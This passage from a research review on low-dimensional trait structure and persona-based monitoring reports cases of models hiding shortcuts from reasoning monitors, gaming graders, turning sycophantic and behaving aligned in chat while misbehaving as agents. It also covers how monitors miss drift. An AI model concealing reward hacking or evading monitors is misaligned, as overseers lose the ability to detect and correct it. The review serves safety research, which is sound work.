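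Kaplan replaced some of the correct medical answers in the training data with subtly harmful ones to create drift of known strength. The table compares the resulting Qwen models with one trained only on correct answers. The middle columns show the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers. The last column shows how far the activations moved along a direction for power-seeking, relative to the model trained only on harmful answers.

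| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model would have passed a safety test with reasoning on, although the same weights gave far worse answers with reasoning off. In a separate run, letting the model reason for just 256 tokens reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that training on direct answers may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect.

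The internal reading tracked the drift well, but Kaplan took it with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show whether the drift is present in the activations while the model reasons. A monitor of a reasoning model would need to detect the drift during reasoning.

Harmless training also changed the reading. Training on correct advice shifted it about twice as much as the further shift from harmful answers, even though correct advice did not make the model behave in a more self-interested way. A monitor that relied on this reading would probably raise an alarm after any fine-tuning. To interpret the reading, Kaplan had to compare each model with one trained on similar harmless data, which a developer may not have.

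A more basic objection is that a monitor covers only the directions someone thought to look for. Anthropic's method starts from a description of a trait, and Kaplan's internal readings cover seven traits. If bad behavior involves an eighth, all seven readings could look normal. Combining traits into one score can also hide a problem. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven dimensions of alignment did not change, although two of them clearly shifted.

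Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, also point out that further training could make a model represent the same trait along a different direction. A monitor would then need a new vector, and its readings from before and after the change might not be comparable.

### Would a thousand dimensions be enough?

Africa and Irving hope to describe the whole structure of a model's dispositions instead of a list of known traits. If a thousand or so dimensions capture how behaviors are related, developers could concentrate on getting those right. They would need less training data for alignment, so they could put more care into each example, and small errors in the data would matter less.

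Africa and Irving extend this hope to future systems because modern training is partly circular. Developers train a model, use it to write new training data, and then train on that data. Africa and Irving think there may be a point in the low-dimensional space from which this process would lead to an aligned superintelligent system. If so, developers would mainly have to find that starting point, since they could not specify every later behavior.

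They worry that constraining a thousand dimensions would push bad behavior into others. For example, suppose a model is rewarded whenever two internal quantities add up to 2, and training makes the smallest changes that achieve this. Both quantities will settle at 1. If developers then penalize changes to the first quantity ten times as heavily, the quantities will instead settle at about 0.18 and 1.82. A monitor on the first quantity would show a drop of more than 80%, but the model would still do exactly what was rewarded.

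Google's experience with Gemini 4 Argon is a real case of displacement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

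Features of the model's solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common, so shortcuts did not become rarer overall. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The run was small and not part of any production model. It illustrates displacement, since the behavior became less visible in the written reasoning, but it doesn't measure dimension because nobody counted the directions involved.

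Misbehavior can also persist in situations that training doesn't cover. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

Africa and Irving therefore recommend that developers avoid training directly against the signals they use for monitoring. Adding a persona vector during training may be safer, because it reduces the pressure to learn a bad trait instead of punishing signs of it. They also note that the success of correcting a model's persona depends on whether the persona accounts for all of the model's goal-directed behavior. If something outside the persona also pursues goals, correcting the persona might not prevent bad behavior.

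### Safeguards that act on skills

If fine-tuning can remove refusals but leaves skills mostly intact, a model that has only learned to refuse is still dangerous when someone who wants to misuse it can fine-tune it. Developers could instead filter the pre-training data to keep dangerous skills out of the model. Anyone who wanted such a skill would then have to teach it to the model, which generally takes far more information than bringing out a skill the model already has.

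If a developer removed everything about cyberattacks from the training data, the model could still be fairly good at hacking, because hacking also draws on general skills such as finding mistakes in code. Removing everything that helps with hacking would probably mean removing much of what helps with programming. Filtering should work better when a harmful task depends on specialized facts that appear in few other places. Even then, a model that can search the web might find the missing facts.

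Filtering is even less suited to stopping a model from deceiving people of its own accord. Deception draws on the same understanding of language and people that makes an assistant useful, so preventing it depends mostly on the model's disposition to be honest.

The case for filtering also doesn't depend on low dimension. If a hundred examples can undo a refusal, it makes little difference to a misuser whether the refusal involved one direction or a thousand. The case rests on the difference between elicitation and acquisition, because restoring a model's willingness to help takes less effort than teaching it the skill.

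### Larger models and longer training

Most of the evidence for low-dimensional traits comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. In the study of 275 roles, describing the personas of the larger models took more components, though size may not have been the reason. If the number of components does grow with size, a monitor that tracks a fixed number of directions would miss more of a model's character as models get larger.

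Long reinforcement learning might also change the structure that models acquire in pre-training. Soubki and colleagues derived an equation for how any trait changes when training makes some responses more likely and others less. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in a response, $T$ its average level, and $\omega$ the response's new probability divided by its old one. If a given response always has the same trait score, the change in one training step is

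$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If training multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the rate of agreement rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen whenever agreeing answers tend to earn more reward, even if the reward has no explicit term for agreement.

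Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Training meant to improve a skill had made it sycophantic, and the equation closely predicted by how much. (A larger model that was already good at arithmetic would have had less to gain from the suggestions.)

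The same equation shows when a low-dimensional description could fail. Suppose every trait $s_i$ is a weighted sum of a few shared factors $f_j$, plus a remainder $e_i$ that belongs to that trait alone. The change in its average level is then

$$\Delta T_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, f_j) + \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, e_i)$$

If the remainders are unrelated to reward, a few covariances determine how every trait changes, and a developer could control all the traits through the shared factors. But if one remainder correlates with reward, training will amplify it at every step, even if it was too small to notice at the start. A space that looks low-dimensional after pre-training could therefore gain new dimensions during long reinforcement learning. Researchers could check for this by repeating the persona measurements at many points in a long training run.

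*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a broader framework for why traits spread, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and provide it, which can earn reward in every environment, unlike a trick that works only in one coding task.

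*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start. If this happens in real models, one disposition could govern behavior across many tasks. Behavior would then be low-dimensional in a sense, but the disposition might not resemble any character from the pre-training data, so monitors built around familiar personas could miss it.

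The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning did what the grader wanted more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning playing a smaller role. The team cautions that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.
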